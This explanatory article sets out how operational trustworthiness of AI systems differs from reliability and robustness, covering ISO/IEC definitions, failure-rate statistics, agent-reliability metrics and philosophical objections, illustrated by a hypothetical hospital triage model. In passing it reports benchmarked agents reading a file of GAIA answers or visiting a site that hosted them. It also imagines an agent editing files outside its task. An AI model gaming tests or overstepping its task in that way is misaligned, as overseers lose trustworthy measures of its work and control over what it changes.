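# Operational Trustworthiness of AI Systems and How It Differs from Reliability

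## What trustworthiness, reliability and robustness mean for a running AI system

Operational trustworthiness is an AI system's ability, while in use, to meet the expectations of the people it affects in a way that others can check. Reliability, the ability to perform as required without failure under stated conditions, is one part of it. Engineers had terms for these properties long before machine learning became common. Standards bodies have since defined them for AI, though not all in the same way.

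An invented but ordinary case helps distinguish these ideas. A hospital's emergency department uses a machine-learning model for triage, the sorting of arriving patients by urgency. A nurse enters a patient's age, complaint, pulse, blood pressure and temperature. The model returns a level from one (see at once) to five (can wait), which the nurse uses to decide who sees a doctor first. Before the hospital bought the model, its maker compared the model's levels with those assigned by experienced clinicians for several thousand past visits and found close agreement.

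That comparison is evidence on the question "does it work?", at least for patients like those in the sample. "Does it still work when conditions vary?" is harder to answer, because the comparison doesn't cover winter influenza, new thermometers that read half a degree low, or busy nights when nurses leave the blood pressure field empty. "Can anyone tell, and do something about it?" is a separate question, since a model could rank patients well for years, in every season, without giving anyone a way to notice its errors, correct them or review them later. For example, the low readings could hide fevers, so that the model ranks patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, as less urgent than they are. Somebody has to be able to see the pattern, the nurse needs a way to overrule the level, and the hospital needs a way to switch the model off or have the maker repair it. Months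 later, a patient's family may want to know what level the model gave and whether anyone questioned it.

### The ISO/IEC definition of trustworthiness

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly write information technology standards. Their specification ISO/IEC TS 5723, *Trustworthiness — Vocabulary* (2022), defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way".

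The word "ability" makes trustworthiness a property of the system. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Trustworthiness characteristics matrix*, a working page that collects definitions from the joint subcommittee on AI, defines trust as the confidence of a user or other stakeholder that a product will behave as intended. Patients can therefore trust a triage model that performs poorly, or distrust one that performs well.

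A stakeholder is anyone with an interest in how the system behaves, including people who never use it. The patients in the waiting room, for example, have the most at stake in the triage model. The nurse wants a quick answer that makes sense to her, while the patients want no dangerously ill person left waiting and their medical details kept private. In a note to the definition, ISO/IEC explains that the characteristics that matter depend on the sector and on the particular product, data and technology.

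The demanding part of the definition is "verifiable", which for ISO/IEC includes being measurable and demonstrable by objective evidence. The hospital has to turn "do not leave dangerously ill people waiting" into a measure, such as the share of patients with confirmed sepsis whom the model put in the two most urgent levels. It also has to keep data from which somebody else could calculate the same figure. If the hospital keeps no record of the model's outputs, the model may meet the expectation perfectly and still not be trustworthy under the definition.

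The specification lists reliability and robustness among fifteen example characteristics. The others are accountability, accuracy, authenticity, availability, controllability, integrity, privacy, quality, resilience, safety, security, transparency and usability. Accountability, controllability and transparency concern what people can find out and do, and a good performance record is little evidence of any of them. ISO/IEC also applies the word "trustworthiness" to organisations. This makes sense in the triage case, because whether anyone ever looks at the sepsis figure depends almost entirely on the hospital rather than the software.

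### Reliability, robustness, resilience and controllability

Most of the definitions in TS 5723 come from older standards. Where fields define a word differently, it sometimes includes both definitions, as it does for reliability and resilience. ISO/IEC 22989, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), is a separate vocabulary that covers only AI. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 reproduces its entries on trustworthiness, which differ from those in TS 5723 in ways that matter for a running system.

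| Property | General vocabulary (TS 5723) | AI vocabulary (22989) |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | For systems: performing as required, without failure, over a given time and under given conditions. For cybersecurity: "consistent intended behaviour and results" | "Consistent intended behaviour and results" |
| Robustness | Maintaining the level of performance "under a variety of circumstances" | Maintaining the level of performance "under any circumstances" |
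| Resilience | For systems: maintaining functions and structure through internal and external change, and degrading gracefully when necessary. For governance: anticipating and adapting to, resisting or quickly recovering from a disruptive event | Recovering operational condition quickly after an incident |
| Controllability | Allowing a human or another external agent to intervene in the system's functioning | The same, for an AI system |

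The systems definition of reliability comes from IEC 60050-192, part of the IEC's electrotechnical vocabulary, and includes a time period and a set of conditions. The notes in ISO/IEC's specification add that the time can be in any suitable unit, such as operating cycles or distance run, as long as the unit is clear. For the triage model, the unit could be the number of patients ranked. The conditions include how people operate the system, the stress on it, its environment and its maintenance. The AI vocabulary instead adopted the cybersecurity definition from ISO/IEC 27000, which includes neither a time period nor conditions. A vendor could call the triage model reliable in that sense without telling the hospital for how long or for which patients. The systems definition is more useful here because engineers can turn it into a probability or a failure rate.

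Even the fuller definition can't be applied until someone decides what counts as a failure. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) requires a definition of failure, a specified range of operation and documented evidence for any reliability claim. If the triage model returns level three where a senior nurse would have given level two, the hospital might count that as a failure, as ordinary disagreement, or as a failure only if the patient later turns out to have been gravely ill. Each choice gives a different reliability figure for the same model.

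ISO/IEC took its definition of robustness from the AI vocabulary, changing "any" to "a variety of" and recording the edit in a source note. The change determines whether anyone can show that a system is robust. Under "any circumstances", a single counterexample refutes the claim, and counterexamples are easy to find for neural networks. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) describes how small alterations to an image can greatly change a network's output. No finite set of tests could establish robustness under "any circumstances", which makes that definition hard to use as part of trustworthiness that has to be verifiable.

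Mathematical proof only partly helps. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023) gives a methodology for proving robustness properties with formal methods, but Wang and colleagues explain that such proofs hold only within a specific range of alterations. The phrase "a variety of circumstances" fits what tests and proofs can show, but somebody has to choose the circumstances. A maker who tests the triage model on blurred handwriting but never on missing blood pressure could correctly claim that it is robust under the circumstances tested, but that would not help the hospital.

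Older software engineering defined robustness rather differently. Bertrand Meyer, who wrote a textbook on object-oriented software, called it the ability "to react appropriately to abnormal conditions", a definition reprinted in *Accountability of Robust and Reliable AI-Enabled Systems* (2025). A model that does not assign a triage level when the blood pressure is missing, and prompts the nurse to decide, is robust by Meyer's definition. Its robustness is doubtful under either ISO/IEC wording, because it has stopped performing at its usual level.

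The standards also disagree on which property contains which. Wang and colleagues found that a draft of the AI vocabulary and an earlier ISO/IEC report treat robustness as the broader term, with reliability and resilience inside it. A draft quality model for AI systems, ISO/IEC 25059, instead places robustness under reliability. They concluded that researchers do not yet fully understand how the three relate. The simplest way to distinguish reliability from robustness is to define reliability as performance within stated conditions and robustness as performance as conditions change. The distinction then depends on which conditions are stated. If the maker adds "thermometers may read up to one degree low" to the stated conditions, how the model performs with such readings becomes a question about its reliability rather than its robustness.

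Resilience concerns how a system handles disruption. When the hospital's records system goes down and the triage model loses half its inputs, a resilient arrangement might fall back on a simple paper-style score, label it clearly, and return to normal once the records come back. The AI vocabulary covers only the quick recovery, while the general one also covers the graceful decline, which matters more to patients waiting during the outage. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a classification of risks for AI auditors, treats "performs correctly" and "fails safely" as different audits with different methods. A hospital that has commissioned only an audit of correct performance knows little about how the system will behave in an outage.

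The last property is controllability. ISO/IEC calls a controllable system "heteronomous", a term its AI vocabulary uses for systems that operate under external intervention, control or oversight. An autonomous system, by contrast, can modify its intended domain of use or its goal without such control. The "external agent" that intervenes need not be human, so a watchdog program that blocks implausible triage levels would qualify. Controllability is a property of the system alone, so an override button makes the triage model controllable even if a junior nurse on the night shift lacks the authority to press it.

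### Where the words come from

Much of this vocabulary comes from dependability engineering, the study of how computer systems fail and how to prevent it. A joint committee of two professional bodies started work on its terms in 1980. In 2004 Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, defined dependability as "the ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted", stressing that the trust must be justified. Because every system sometimes fails, they added a second definition as a test, which says that a dependable system avoids failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. They defined reliability as "continuity of correct service" and made it one attribute of dependability, alongside availability, safety, integrity and maintainability. They classed robustness as a secondary attribute, meaning dependability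 despite external faults.

They also distinguished faults, errors and failures, which ordinary speech often treats as the same thing. A fault is the cause of an error, such as the thermometer that reads low. An error is a wrong part of the system's state, such as a stored temperature of 37.8 degrees for a patient whose temperature is 38.3. A failure is a departure from correct service, such as assigning level four to someone who needed level two. Many errors never become failures, because the other inputs outweigh the wrong one. Staff can therefore catch the faulty thermometer before it harms anyone if they check the incoming temperatures, but they will learn of it late if they check only for harm.

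Avižienis and colleagues also recognized failures in which a system does what its specification requires but the specification is wrong. The triage model was specified to agree with past clinicians. If those clinicians tended to underrate chest pain in women, the model meets its specification by doing the same. Objective evidence does not fix this. According to a note that ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 reproduces in its AI vocabulary, verification gives assurance only that a product conforms to its specification. Somebody still has to compare the specification with what stakeholders expect.

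Avižienis and colleagues compared dependability and trustworthiness in 2004 and judged them "essentially equivalent in their goals". The later ISO/IEC definition is wider in one respect, because it refers to "stakeholders" and so directly includes the patient's expectations. The 2004 scheme defines service as the system's behaviour as its users perceive it, and it covers people other than users chiefly through safety, the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment.

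That wording dates from 2019. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *Trustworthiness* (2026), a page on the joint committee's work, records that a group called AG 7 gathered contributions to an inventory of trustworthiness standards and proposed the definition based on what they had in common. The committee then replaced AG 7 with a standing working group, WG 13, which now has 124 members from 20 countries. As of October 2026, WG 13's fuller overview of the subject, ISO/IEC 31303, was at the ballot stage for draft standards. The working group had also decided to form a subgroup to look for gaps between the vocabularies of its projects.

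### What "operational" adds

Neither TS 5723 nor the AI vocabulary defines "operational trustworthiness", and people use the phrase and its relatives loosely. In *Making Trustworthiness Operational*, Pohlmann and Coester (2026) say a company makes trustworthiness operational by building it into daily development and governance. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) uses "operational definition" to mean one concrete enough for practitioners to work with, and the people questioned for it mostly named robustness, repeatability and reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) avoids the word "trustworthiness" because the term includes fairness, transparency, accountability and privacy, which the paper places outside its "operational scope".

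ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering — Systems and software assurance* defines terms for assurance, the discipline of giving people justified confidence in a system. But the final draft of its vocabulary excludes services that somebody operates and manages on an ongoing basis, such as a triage model in daily use.

Operational trustworthiness can be defined, close to the ISO/IEC wording, as the trustworthiness of a system while it runs. It requires people to notice, correct and record departures from what stakeholders expect. Noticing and recording follow fairly directly from "verifiable", because the maker's comparison with past visits is evidence about the model and the patients of that time, and the hospital needs newer evidence once the thermometers change. Correction goes a little beyond the wording. A system whose failures people can see but not stop is still verifiable,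 strictly speaking, but it will not meet stakeholders' expectations for long.

More than one organisation is usually responsible for these tasks. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it under its own authority. The maker of the triage model is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. According to *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026), the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to complete a conformity assessment before the system reaches the market, and afterwards to collect and analyse information about its performance and risks in real use. The provider can retrain the model but has never seen the hospital's new thermometers, and the hospital may not know that the model is sensitive to them.

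A statement of the operating conditions links the two. These conditions are the inputs, users, environment and tasks for which someone has assessed the system. For the triage model, they might be adult patients, complete vital signs from a given type of instrument, trained nurses, and the task of sorting but not diagnosing. A system can leave its operating conditions even when the model hasn't changed. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* gives examples from newer systems, in which an updated document collection, a delayed monitor or an overly broad permission undermines an otherwise capable model.

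Nobody can fully specify the operating conditions of an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by using software tools. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* points out that an agent may meet web pages, tools and instructions that no one listed at design time. The provider can still state the test conditions, but the deployer has to find out during use how far the actual conditions differ from them.

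## How reliability and robustness are measured

Reliability engineers usually express reliability as a probability over a period of use. If a system fails at a constant rate λ, the probability that it runs for a period t without failing is

R(t) = exp(−λt)

For the hospital's triage model, t can be a number of patients. Suppose the model makes a dangerous error for one patient in 10,000 on average, so λ is 0.0001 per patient. Over the next 1,000 patients, λt is 0.1, and the chance of no dangerous error is exp(−0.1), or about 90%. Over the next 10,000 patients, that chance is about 37%.

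The formula assumes that every decision carries the same small risk, whatever happened before it. It also assumes that the mix of inputs, which engineers call the operational profile, stays the same as when λ was estimated. The failure rate is an average over this mix, so it can change even if the model doesn't. Suppose the triage model makes a dangerous error for one in 200 patients without a blood pressure reading and one in 20,000 of the others. If 1% of patients lack a reading, the overall rate is about one in 10,000. If a busy winter raises that share to 10%, the rate becomes about one in 1,800, and the chance of getting through 1,000 patients without a dangerous error falls from 90% to 58%.

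To predict software's reliability from tests, testers therefore have to draw inputs in the same proportions as they occur in use, as Littlewood and Strigini (1993) stated in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They added that the same program can be much more reliable for one user than for another, and that nobody knew how to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in a different one.

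### How much testing a claim needs

A system that passes every trial in a test may still have a failure rate above zero. If the chance of failure on each trial is p, and the trials are independent, the chance of passing n trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound, the highest failure rate at which the system would still pass every trial one time in twenty. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is close to 3/n. To support a claim of at most one failure in 10,000 decisions, testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, they need about 47,000 in total.

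The maker of the triage model compared it with clinicians on 3,000 past visits. Even if the maker had found no dangerous errors, the comparison would have ruled out only failure rates above one in 1,000.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result with Bayesian statistics, which combine test results with an observer's prior belief. For an observer with no prior belief, a system that has run for a time t₀ without failing has a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) of running for a further time t. They applied this to a common requirement for civil aircraft, fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. To have an even chance of seeing a billion more hours without failure, the observer would first have to see a billion hours without failure, which is about 114,000 years on a single machine. The requirement is reasonable, since it implies about a 10% chance of one such failure in a fleet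 of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

Removing faults during testing improves reliability, but with diminishing returns. In data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed from a command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear early, so the faults that remain tend to cause failures only rarely. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so testers need another long run without failures before they can trust the repaired program.

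Running a second system alongside the first probably reduces failures less than it would if their errors were independent. If two triage models each made a dangerous error for one patient in 100, and their errors were independent, both would be wrong about the same patient only once in 10,000. Littlewood and Strigini explained why independence is a poor assumption. An input that causes one program to fail is probably difficult, so it is more likely to make the other fail too. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* cites a recent experiment in which agents that used the same model showed a strong tendency to fail together.

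Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject two decades later in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and found their basic message still valid. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, but this made other doubts more important, such as whether testers can trust the software that runs the tests and the "oracle" that judges the outputs. Littlewood and Strigini also explained that the limit on what testing can support depends on the system, the available evidence and the confidence that people require, and that it is not a fixed number, contrary to a common reading of their earlier paper.

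### Twelve metrics for AI agents

The classical definition of reliability is hard to apply to AI agents. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Stephan Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University explain that it requires a clear idea of failure, a known operational profile and stated operating conditions. Agents currently have none of these. For example, people may disagree about whether an agent failed if it reached the right result by an unsafe route. The researchers measured kinds of behaviour that are recurring concerns in aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields, instead of estimating a probability of failure-free operation. They grouped twelve metrics into four dimensions, with scores from 0 to 1.

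| Dimension | Metric | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | (2p − 1)², averaged over tasks, where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed |
| Consistency | Mix of actions | One minus the difference between runs in how often each type of action occurs |
| Consistency | Order of actions | One minus the share of steps that would have to change to turn one run's sequence into another's |
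| Consistency | Resources | exp(−v), where v is the relative variation in cost, time and similar quantities |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with tool faults divided by baseline accuracy, with a maximum of 1 |
| Robustness | Environment | The same ratio, with changed data formats and tool interfaces |
| Robustness | Prompts | The same ratio, with reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | One minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
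| Predictability | Discrimination | The chance that a successful task had higher stated confidence than a failed one |
| Predictability | Brier score | One minus the mean squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome (1 or 0) |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule |
| Safety | Harm severity | One minus the average severity in tasks where it broke a rule |

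The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks in which an agent searches the web, reads files or runs code to find a short factual answer. In τ-bench, a customer service agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings in a database. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because another group had found errors in the other 24. Each model attempted each task five times. Where possible, the researchers set the temperature, which controls deliberate randomness in a model's output, to zero. The remaining variation came from sources such as rounding differences and server load.

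To measure robustness, the researchers reworded each instruction in five ways, adding typing errors and abbreviations like those of real users. They also renamed data fields, changed date formats, and injected faults such as timeouts into tool calls with a probability of 0.2. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. They then used GPT-4o, a language model, to find rule violations in the transcripts and judge their severity.

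### How to read the scores

If an agent succeeds in nine runs out of ten on a task, p is 0.9 and its outcome consistency is (2 × 0.9 − 1)², or 0.64. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0. One that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, because the metric measures consistency separately from ability. Consistent failure is useful to a deployer, who can find out which tasks the agent always fails and give them to somebody else.

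Five runs give only a coarse estimate. A single failure in five reduces a task's score from 1 to 0.36. A task with a true success rate of 50% would score about 0.2 on average instead of 0, because five runs can't split evenly and sometimes agree by chance. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's online dashboard, the formula was corrected after four readers noticed that the preprint's version gave a score of 0 to every task with mixed results.

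Robustness is the ratio of accuracy under changed conditions to baseline accuracy. If an agent solves 80% of tasks normally and 72% with reworded instructions, its prompt robustness is 0.9. A weak agent can score as well as a strong one if its accuracy falls by the same proportion. The ratio compares only averages, so it does not reflect changes that cancel out. If rewording makes an agent fail ten tasks it had solved and solve ten it had failed, its robustness is still 1.

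Calibration and discrimination measure different uses of confidence. Suppose an agent succeeds at 70% of its tasks and reports 70% confidence every time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its discrimination is 0.5, no better than chance, so a deployer can't use its confidence to choose which results to check. The Brier score combines the two measures, and the researchers use it alone as the predictability score.

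The Brier score also depends on accuracy, which weakens the researchers' claim that their metrics are independent of it. An agent with 80% accuracy could score 0.84 by reporting 80% confidence for every task. The most accurate agent on Princeton University's dashboard, with 80.0% accuracy, scored 0.81, and its discrimination was 0.54. It would have had a better predictability score if it had reported its average success rate for every task.

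The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. The researchers left safety out because an average can hide rare but severe harm, and they instead treat any decline in safety as a separate, hard constraint on deployment. Their safety score is one minus the frequency of violations multiplied by their average severity, where severity is 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. An agent whose only violations are high-severity ones in 1% of tasks would score 0.99. If its other three scores were 0.8, including safety would raise its overall score to about 0.85. The safety score alone would not distinguish this agent from one with low-severity violations in 4% of tasks, which would also score 0.99.

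An older model's results show how uninformative the overall reliability score can be by itself. According to Princeton University's results page *Claude 3 Haiku*, the model solved 20.5% of the tasks in τ-bench and broke at least one rule in about 64% of them. Its overall reliability was still 0.70, helped by scores of 0.98 for robustness and 0.76 for outcome consistency.

### What the tests found

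Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. In the dashboard's main table, which averages the two benchmarks, accuracy ranges from 17% to 80% and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. These ranges are not directly comparable, because even an agent that fails most tasks can score fairly high on reliability. The results for the separate dimensions of reliability are more informative.

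Outcome consistency was low, with averages between 0.55 and 0.87. Agents usually chose similar types of action on each run but took them in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to solve a task.

Most models handled tool faults well but varied in their sensitivity to reworded instructions, with prompt robustness scores from 0.76 to 0.96. The researchers found this contrast counterintuitive. However, their fault test was milder than its 0.2 probability of a fault per call suggests. In the published pseudocode, the testing software retries a faulty call up to three times, with a higher chance of success each time. Only about one fault in ten, or 2% of all calls, ends in an error that the agent has to handle.

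Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where recent models estimated their average success rate better than earlier ones but were no better at identifying the tasks they would fail. Recent models also broke fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation on τ-bench, and severe violations were rare.

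The τ-bench results cannot show how rare severe violations are in use. Five runs of each of 26 tasks give 130 runs, so by the 3/n bound, a model with no severe violations in these runs could still have a true rate of about 2%. The real uncertainty is larger, because five attempts at the same task are not independent and the tasks are not a sample of customer requests.

The final version of the study added four of its 15 models: GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. All four were clearly more accurate than earlier models, but Princeton University reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors on GAIA. Results also depended heavily on the benchmark. Princeton's *Agent: GPT-5.5* gives that model a consistency of 0.84 on one benchmark and 0.61 on the other. As of late November 2026, the dashboard had no results for Claude Opus 4.8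 or later models, so the findings may not describe the agents that companies deploy now.

The researchers also found problems in their own test setup. Agents could open a file that contained the GAIA answers, and in many cases they went straight to a website that hosted them. A missing software component made agents fail every task that used a particular type of spreadsheet. The researchers fixed these problems for the final version. Such faults can change a score without any change in the agent, which illustrates the concern that Littlewood and Strigini raised in 2011.

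### Does enough capability make reliability redundant?

Reliability needs to be measured separately from accuracy because two models with the same imperfect accuracy can fail in very different ways. One may fail on a fixed set of tasks, which a deployer can identify and guard against, while the other fails on a different set each time. One objection is that a sufficiently capable model would also be reliable, so separate measurement is unnecessary. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* accepts this for a model with perfect accuracy, which would always succeed and could always be certain. But the researchers reply that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that people keep designing harder benchmarks as models improve.

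The dashboard partly supports the objection, since the six most accurate agents also have the six highest reliability scores. This is partly because the Brier score depends on accuracy. But the relationship is weaker further down the table, where agents with accuracies of 28% and 47% both have an overall reliability of 0.76. Accuracy predicts reliability fairly well across very different models, but a deployer choosing between models of similar accuracy would still need to measure reliability separately.

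The researchers acknowledge several limits. They used two benchmarks, with only one scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools) for each. The language model that judged safety can make mistakes, and others could reasonably choose different metrics or weights. Setting the temperature to zero may have made the agents look more reliable than they would be at the settings that give the highest accuracy. High consistency isn't always desirable, since a brainstorming tool that produces the same ideas every time is not much use. They also warn that developers could improve the scores without fixing the failures behind them.

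### Measuring reliability in use

To estimate a failure rate in actual use, engineers need to know how much the system was used as well as how often it failed. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, published in September 2026, Rong Pan, Yili Hong and Min Xie demonstrate this with records of driverless cars on public roads in California from December 2017 to November 2019. They counted disengagements, events in which a car left autonomous mode. Waymo had 224 and Zoox had 58, but Waymo's cars had driven much further. Zoox's rate was therefore about seven times as high, at 0.593 disengagements per 1,000 miles compared with 0.083 for Waymo.

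The same records show how assuming a constant, independent risk can mislead. After the authors allowed for mileage and a steady trend, Waymo's monthly disengagement counts still had about twice the variance that independent failures would produce, and Pony AI's had about three times as much. Waymo's rate appeared to fall by 2% a month, but the authors could not distinguish this from no change once they accounted for the extra variation. Falls of 7% a month at Cruise and 14% at Pony AI remained clear. These falls show improvement only in disengagements, which are not crashes and do not include dangerous situations in which nobody took over.

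No comparable field records exist for AI agents. Registries of AI incidents describe failures but omit how many tasks the agents completed, so they can help people identify causes but not calculate failure rates. The survey recommends that deployers record each failure alongside the number of tool calls or hours of work, the software version and the tools in use.

They also extend reliability, adding recoverability and governability to consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Recoverability is whether failures can be detected, stopped, reversed or contained. Its measures include the mean time to detect a failure, the mean time to repair it, and how often a rollback to an earlier state succeeds. Governability is whether people can audit and constrain a system's decisions over time, which includes tracing where information came from and deleting it when required. With these additions,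 reliability covers much of what the ISO/IEC vocabulary lists separately under trustworthiness.

The survey also counts failures differently. It treats a correct answer reached through unsound reasoning as a failure, and counts it as a success when a system notices that its reasoning is unsupported and refers the case to a person. A benchmark such as GAIA, which compares the final answer with a stored one, would score both cases the opposite way.

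For the triage model, the hospital might measure recoverability as the time from when a batch of thermometers begins to read low until patients are getting correct triage levels again. It could not measure this by running the model on past visits, because the time also depends on the hospital's staff and procedures.

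## Why a reliable system may not be trustworthy

A triage model could keep a very low failure rate for years and still not be trustworthy under the ISO/IEC definition, for three reasons. First, reliability depends on a stated requirement, which may leave out something that stakeholders expect. Second, a system may be reliable without anyone being able to check that it is. Third, the usual measure of reliability, the chance of running without failure, does not cover what happens after a failure. Each claim faces an objection, and some of the objections are partly right.

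### Requirements, evidence and failures

Whoever defines a failure also decides whose expectations count. *Quasi-Metacognitive Machines* (Dorsch and Deroy, 2024) discusses the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which helps child welfare staff decide whether to investigate a call about possible mistreatment. The tool uses hundreds of pieces of data to score how likely child welfare services are to be involved with the case in the long term. A family would probably care more about whether the score reflects danger to the child. Parents in a custody dispute, for example, sometimes report each other repeatedly, which could increase the involvement of services without any increase in danger. The tool could therefore predict involvement reliably and still not do what the family expects.

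An engineer could reply that the requirement was incomplete and should have included the missing expectation. This is often true, but it assumes that people know their expectations in advance and agree on them. The agency and the families may want different things, and some expectations become clear only when a system violates them. Still, the reply weakens the argument, because a system that reliably met a complete requirement would meet stakeholders' expectations, and only the problem of checking would remain.

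Even if a triage model makes only one dangerous error in 10,000 patients, a hospital without test data or records of the model's outputs has no good grounds for believing that figure.

People can sensibly trust a system they can't check themselves if somebody else checks it. Airline passengers, for example, rely on mechanics and regulators to inspect the engines. The ISO/IEC definition requires only that somebody can verify the system, not that every stakeholder does so. Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, describe a theory in which a physician trusts a medical AI system by relying on it without continuing to monitor it. This saves the physician time, but it is reasonable only if somebody else is still checking the system. Old checks also lose their value. Ferrario and Hatherley point out that an unannounced update can undermine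 a user's grounds for relying on a system, because the user learned how to interpret the earlier version.

The narrow definition of reliability does not cover what happens after a failure. Two triage models can be equally likely to run for a given period without failing, even if staff notice one model's failures within minutes and the other's only after a month. Engineers have separate measures for this, such as the mean time to repair. The omission would matter little for a system that almost never failed, but Littlewood and Strigini showed that testers can rarely establish such low failure rates, so people usually have to plan for failures.

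### A comparison of two systems

In a hypothetical comparison, System A gives the wrong triage level to 1% of patients and flags none of these errors. System B is wrong about 3% of patients, but it passes 5% of all cases to a senior nurse, including 90% of those it gets wrong. This leaves unflagged errors for only 0.3% of System B's patients, compared with 1% of System A's.

| Per 10,000 patients | System A | System B |
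|---|---|---|
| Wrong levels | 100 | 300 |
| Cases passed to a nurse | 0 | 500 |
| Wrong levels among the cases passed on | 0 | 270 |
| Wrong levels that nobody is warned about | 100 | 30 |

A's error rate is a third of B's. But if the nurse corrects every error in the cases that B passes on, only 30 patients keep a wrong level, compared with 100 under A. The hospital can't get the same benefit by adding reviews to A. If a nurse checked 500 of A's cases at random, about five would be wrong, and about 95 errors would remain. More than half of the cases that B passes on are wrong, so reviewing them catches far more errors per case.

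*Generative AI for trustworthy systems* reports the same difficulty from a development lead at an airline crew-planning company, who called it the "8 out of 10 correct" problem. Most outputs are right, but without a reliable way to tell which are wrong, people can't safely use any of them unchecked.

B's advantage depends on how accurate the nurse is. If she decides each of the 500 cases afresh, the total number of wrong levels is 30 plus the number she gets wrong. This is lower than A's 100 only if her error rate is below 14%. An error rate of 10% gives 80 wrong levels, and 20% gives 130. B probably passes on the difficult cases, so her error rate may be higher than on ordinary patients. A reviewer who approves everything leaves all 300 errors in place.

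Slow reviews can also make B worse. A patient with sepsis who waits an hour for the nurse's decision may come to more harm than under A, even if the nurse gets the level right. B also hands over about seven cases for each error it avoids compared with A, even if the reviews are perfect, and 25 if the nurse gets 10% of the cases wrong. That many reviews might be worthwhile in an emergency department but not for sorting holiday photographs, where users expect speed and can easily put up with a few mistakes.

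The hospital also needs evidence that B passes on nine tenths of its errors. The nurse sees only the 500 cases, so someone has to check a sample of the other 9,500, where about three in 1,000 should be wrong if the nine-tenths figure is correct. Suppose the faulty thermometers make B overconfident, so that it passes on only two thirds of its 300 errors. It then leaves 100 errors unmarked, as many as A does. The nurse finds 200 errors instead of 270, which could look like an improvement.

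An engineer could fairly treat B and the nurse as one system that is more reliable than A, with an error rate of 0.3% if her reviews are perfect. The comparison still shows that a model's own error rate is a poor guide to how much trust the whole system deserves.

### Can anyone trust a machine?

Some philosophers object to the word "trustworthy". Many of them distinguish trust from reliance, which means acting on the assumption that someone or something will behave in a certain way. Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), wrote about people rather than machines and argued that trust is reliance on another person's good will. For example, Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them. Shoppers who no longer trust strangers not to poison the food on the shelves may still rely on the strangers'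 fear of security guards.

Baier also analysed trust as leaving something one values in the care of another person, who has some discretion within limits. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple is untrustworthy as a babysitter, even if the intention is kind. This part of the account depends on the limits of the task rather than on motives, so it applies easily to an AI agent that completes its task and then changes files nobody asked it to change.

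If trustworthiness requires good will, however, no current AI system can be trustworthy, which is the conclusion of *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020). Ryan accepts that AI can be competent, that people can have confidence in it and that they are vulnerable to its errors. But Ryan argues that people have no reason to feel betrayed when AI fails, just as they have none when an elevator breaks down, because AI has no feelings towards them and can't take responsibility for its actions. To support the claim that good behaviour isn't sufficient for trust, Ryan also uses another philosopher's example of a sexist employer who treats female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. His staff can rely on him, but most people would hesitate to call him trustworthy, even if his conduct is faultless.

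Ryan was responding to the 2019 ethics guidelines of a European Commission expert group, which applied the idea of trustworthiness to the technology as well as to the people behind it. Zanotti and colleagues report that one member of the group, Thomas Metzinger, called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense". Ryan's best practical argument is that if faulty software makes a self-driving car crash, the manufacturer should not be able to avoid blame by pointing to the car's autonomy. Ryan fears that calling the car trustworthy would make this easier.

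Ryan does not object to trusting people or companies. eBay users, for example, rely on the site's algorithms and trust the company. The survey *Exploring the landscape of trustworthy artificial intelligence* similarly describes people as relying on a technology and trusting its supplier. *Network of AI and trustworthy* (2023) keeps the term "trustworthy AI" but requires both reliable technology and trustworthy people around it. These views are compatible with the working definition of operational trustworthiness, in which people and software share the tasks of noticing, correcting and recording.

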